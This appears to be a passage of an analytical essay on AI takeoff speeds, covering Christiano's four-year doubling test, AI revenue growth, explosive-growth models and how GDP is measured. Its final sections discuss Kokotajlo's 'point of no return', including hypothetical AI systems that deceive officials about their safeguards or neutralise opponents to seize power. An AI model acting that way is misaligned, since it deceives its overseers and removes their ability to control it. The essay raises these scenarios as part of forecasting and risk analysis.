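### How long AI stays ordinary

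The table shows how large the AI industry is when it raises world growth above the 1964 record, and when it raises it to 19 percent, the rate at which output doubles in four years. The calculations assume that the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year and that AI replaces no other output.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI's share when world growth passes 6.6% | Time since AI was 1% | AI's share when world growth reaches 19% | Time since AI was 1% |
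|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% | 7 months | 8% | 2 years |
| 2 | 3.7% | 2 years | 16% | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 | 8% | 5.6 years | 34% | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 13% | 12 years | 59% | 21 years |

If AI output triples every year, AI grows from 1 to 10 percent of the world economy in a little over two years, and adds as much as 20 percentage points to world growth the year after. If half of AI's new output replaces other output, AI has to be about twice as large to break the 1964 record for world growth. That delays breaking the record by only about eight months if AI output is tripling every year, or 14 months if it is doubling.

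An industry that takes twenty years to grow from 0.1 to 1 percent of world GDP increases its share by about 12 percent a year. At that rate it would need about thirty more years to break the record, and by then it would make up more than a quarter of the world economy. Few industries keep growing for that long. Chips' share stopped rising at around half a percent and stayed there for two decades, so the outcomes in the lower rows of the table may well never happen.

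### The four-year test

Even a slow takeoff, by Paul Christiano's test, would include four years of growth faster than any in the world's economic statistics. His test requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or 18.9 percent a year, which is nearly three times the 1964 record. At the record rate, doubling would take 11 years.

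Some countries have come closer. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson discusses the objection that even China never sustained growth above 10 percent while catching up with richer countries. An economy growing by 10 percent a year grows by only 46 percent in four years and takes a little over seven to double. Growth can be higher in a single year. Visual Capitalist lists 13.5 percent for Ireland and 11.7 percent for Chile in 2021, but multinational companies' accounts can inflate Irish GDP, and Chile was recovering from the pandemic.

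China's catch-up growth is an imperfect precedent for the world, because China could adopt machines and methods that other countries had already developed. It does show that a very large society can function while its economy grows by 10 percent a year, but no society of that size is known to have grown by 19 percent a year for long.

A slow takeoff looks more normal when compared with how sharply growth has sped up in the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a scaled version of the test to estimates of world output going back thousands of years, checking whether each doubling in n years came after an earlier doubling in at most 4n years. It found only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier 4,000-year period, and it probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000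 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for these periods are very rough.

By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. But the rule guarantees little warning. According to the essay *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings of world output since the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the current one is taking more than 20. Since the doubling that ended in 1975 took only 15 years, growth could jump from today's rate to a four-year doubling without breaking the rule.

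The same series can also support the opposite forecast. One reader of *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6 percent to about 3.5 percent. Earlier, three doublings had always brought faster growth, so the reader suggests that growth may already have peaked.

### Which growth rates of AI would pass the test?

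Gradual progress in AI can still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI may have little effect on GDP until it is about to transform the economy, because it starts as a small share of the total.

A commenter who appears to be Christiano replies with a simple model in which AI and people do the same work, so total output is the sum of what each produces. If AI's output triples every year, world output first doubles in one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1 percent as much as people did. Over those four years, AI's rise to parity nearly doubles world output, and growth in human output takes it past double, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow.

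If human output grows by 3 percent a year, takeoff in this model is slow only if AI grows by less than a factor of about 3.2 a year. If AI grows fivefold a year, world output rises by only 49 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and if AI grows tenfold, world output rises by 26 percent. AI sales have recently grown both faster and slower than the 3.2 threshold. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 4.5-fold in the first ten months of 2026, which would lead to a fast takeoff if it continued, but the autumn pace of 2 to 3 times a year would lead to a slow one. For either outcome, the pace would have to last until AI made up a large part of the world economy.

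The commenter expects several things to slow AI down before then: people and AI produce more together than separately, computers take time to build, and investment cannot keep rising as fast as it has. But if companies use most of their AI to improve AI, progress could speed up when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. The commenter puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30, but nearly all of that probability is for cases close to the threshold for counting as fast.

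Forecasters were similarly divided. In April 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was a 57 percent chance of a slow takeoff. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), a corresponding test with longer periods, was 61 percent, though only 45 people had answered.

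Passing the test would leave little time to adapt. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. It gives Davidson's later estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### What forecasters can use while AI stays in range

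As long as world growth stays near 3 percent, past experience remains a good guide to most of the economy. Banks can use old default rates to price loans, and power companies can plan from past growth in demand. Lenders setting interest rates and companies signing long-term contracts also assume that the economy will look roughly like today's. At 19 percent growth, the world economy would be 2.4 times as large after five years, and few loans or contracts would have allowed for that.

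Forecasters need a separate reference class for each quantity, because the quantities leave their historical ranges at different times. Forecasts of AI sales based on the growth of ordinary firms have already been far too low. But ignoring AI will probably add an error of only a fraction of a percentage point to a forecast of next year's world GDP growth based on the last sixty years. That error would grow to about one point if AI were 1 percent of GDP and doubling each year, and to ten points if AI were 10 percent of GDP and still doubling.

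AI's growth rate affects laws and regulations more directly. If a law takes two years to pass, an AI industry growing 1.3-fold a year will be 1.7 times as large by then, while one that triples each year will be nine times as large. Market prices can react sooner than laws or statistics because investors trade on what they expect. But they provide early warning only if investors see the change coming, and prices in 2026 also reflect doubts about whether AI companies will earn back what they spend.

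### Would growth become explosive?

How long the world stays within the range of past experience after AI reaches 1 percent of world GDP depends on whether AI can eventually replace most human work. If it can, standard models of economic growth predict explosive growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu explain in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023).

Their main argument is that AI would remove the limit set by the number of people, the one important input that money cannot quickly buy more of. New ideas can be used everywhere at once, so doubling both workers and machines should more than double output. According to Open Philanthropy's report, a feedback loop sped up growth for most of history, because richer societies had more children, who then produced more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, and growth per person settled at a steady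 rate. AI workers would restore the loop, since companies could use their profits to build more of them.

Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, which now includes AI workers. Growth keeps accelerating if:

λ/φ + β > 1

λ/φ measures how much technology improves when research spending rises, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. One estimate from US data is 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. If doubling the number of machines and AI workers doubles output, β is 1, well above that threshold.

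A second calculation assumes no new technology. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of building an AI that does one worker's job is at most s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on the computing power of the human brain, so a savings rate of 20 percent would be enough. But if the cost were $50,000, the economy would have to save 46 percent of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to save everything.

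The main counterargument, which underlies Charles Jones's calculation, is that tasks AI cannot do would hold back the rest. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* accepts that this could prevent explosive growth if, for example, a quarter of tasks still needed people and other tasks could not make up for them. It also gives weight to the possibility that regulation blocks AI or that automation takes a century. It gives less weight to physical limits, because energy use could grow a thousandfold before reaching them.

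Davidson answers the objection that 30 percent growth is too far outside the historical range by noting that the same reasoning would have failed before. World growth rose from about 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year over some 6,000 years, then to 3 percent in a little over 150. This shows that growth can exceed its historical range, but not that it will do so soon. Growth in the richest countries has not sped up for more than a century.

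The evidence from individual industries has changed since Davidson wrote. He discusses seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of explosive growth in US data up to 2014. Five showed no movement towards it, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would not come until around 2100. Davidson considered this a good reason to doubt explosive growth within twenty years, but noted that machine learning might be an early sign because its market was growing quickly, with forecast growth of 42 percent a year. AI sales are now growing much faster than that, although many small industries have grown fast without affecting world growth.

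Davidson gives explosive growth about a 30 percent chance by 2100, and Erdil and Besiroglu give it about a 50 percent chance this century. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert gave at least a 90 percent chance that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey did not mention AI or show the experts how growth had accelerated before 1900. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58 percent chance that world GDP would grow 30 percent in some year within 15 years of human-level AI.

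These arguments are about AI that can do most of what people do. AI could reach 1 percent of world GDP with far narrower abilities, by writing software and answering customers.

### What counts as a doubling of output?

Whether a takeoff passes the four-year test also depends on how statisticians measure real output. Suppose AI makes up 0.5 percent of world GDP, its sales double in a year and its price halves, so people use four times as much. The extra AI adds 1.5 percentage points to growth at last year's prices, but 0.75 at this year's prices. Both methods are valid, and both give more than the 0.5 points calculated from sales alone.

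The difference matters more when AI makes many other things cheap. Suppose half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper and the other half stays the same price. The old basket now costs 55 percent as much, so the same income buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If the first half had become 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same income would buy only 2.0 times as many. That further advance, though enormous, would barely raise this measure of output, because the goods that had not become cheaper would make up most of the basket's cost.

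New goods make comparisons across centuries even harder. *Hyperbolic growth* explains, in a reply to a reader, that the economic historian Brad DeLong publishes two estimates of world output. One measures wealth roughly by how much food people could produce, and the other adds a bonus for new kinds of goods. The essay's doubling times come from the first, which shows slower growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoid some of this ambiguity by using the figure a competent statistical agency would publish, including new products. That makes the test easier to apply, but the agency could still report normal growth while AI changed many things the agency measures poorly. In the comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the commenter thinks it fairly likely that the same takeoff would be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on the value placed on AI's own research.

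### Could the decisive moment come before GDP moves?

All of this assumes that unusual economic growth would come before, or along with, whatever makes AI dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo disputes that in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance that it comes years before world growth speeds up.

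AI speeds up growth only after companies have designed products around it, built factories and displaced older competitors. Gaining political influence could take less time and far less AI. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one very capable adviser. That is $365 million a year, or about 0.0003 percent of world GDP. An AI with aims of its own might achieve them without taking over a government, by persuading officials that its safeguards work and that the people asking for more are too cautious.

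Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which the four-year test gives the wrong answer. In the first, people see many profitable uses of AI and several smaller failures, and have years to become alarmed, but products spread so slowly that world growth later jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent. This takeoff counts as fast under the test, despite the years of warning. In the second, a government project suddenly creates human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is so expensive that the economy still takes four years to double. This takeoff counts as slow, although the decisive moment came with little warning. A thousand copies running around the clock would cost about $88 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of world GDP, so the size of the AI industry might not have given people much warning either.

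His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. But growth had already begun to accelerate, which weakens the example. In the series from *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1570 took about 600 years and the next took 200. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a defender of the example replies that 1700 was about when an observer could first have noticed the acceleration, and that by then it was too late. Either way, European empires were made up of people who needed years to cross oceans and settle land, so their history is poor evidence about how quickly AI could gain power.

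Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the test for a similar reason. Yudkowsky forecast normal growth until an abrupt end, which rules out a four-year doubling. He thought world GDP tends to return to its trend until something powerful enough pushes it off for good.

Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come before GDP growth speeds up, though he accepts that it could also come at the same time or years later. His argument still shows that normal GDP growth is weak evidence of safety, because the abilities that raise output differ from those that win power, and the two take different amounts of time to have an effect.

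He would instead judge a takeoff by what happens before the first potential point of no return. He counts it as slower if, by then, people have been able to learn from smaller failures, the most advanced systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects share the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are harder to establish than a GDP figure, but people can look for them without waiting for annual statistics. Rapid growth in AI sales probably makes people more aware of AI and attracts more developers, but it does little to ensure that the first serious failure is small.
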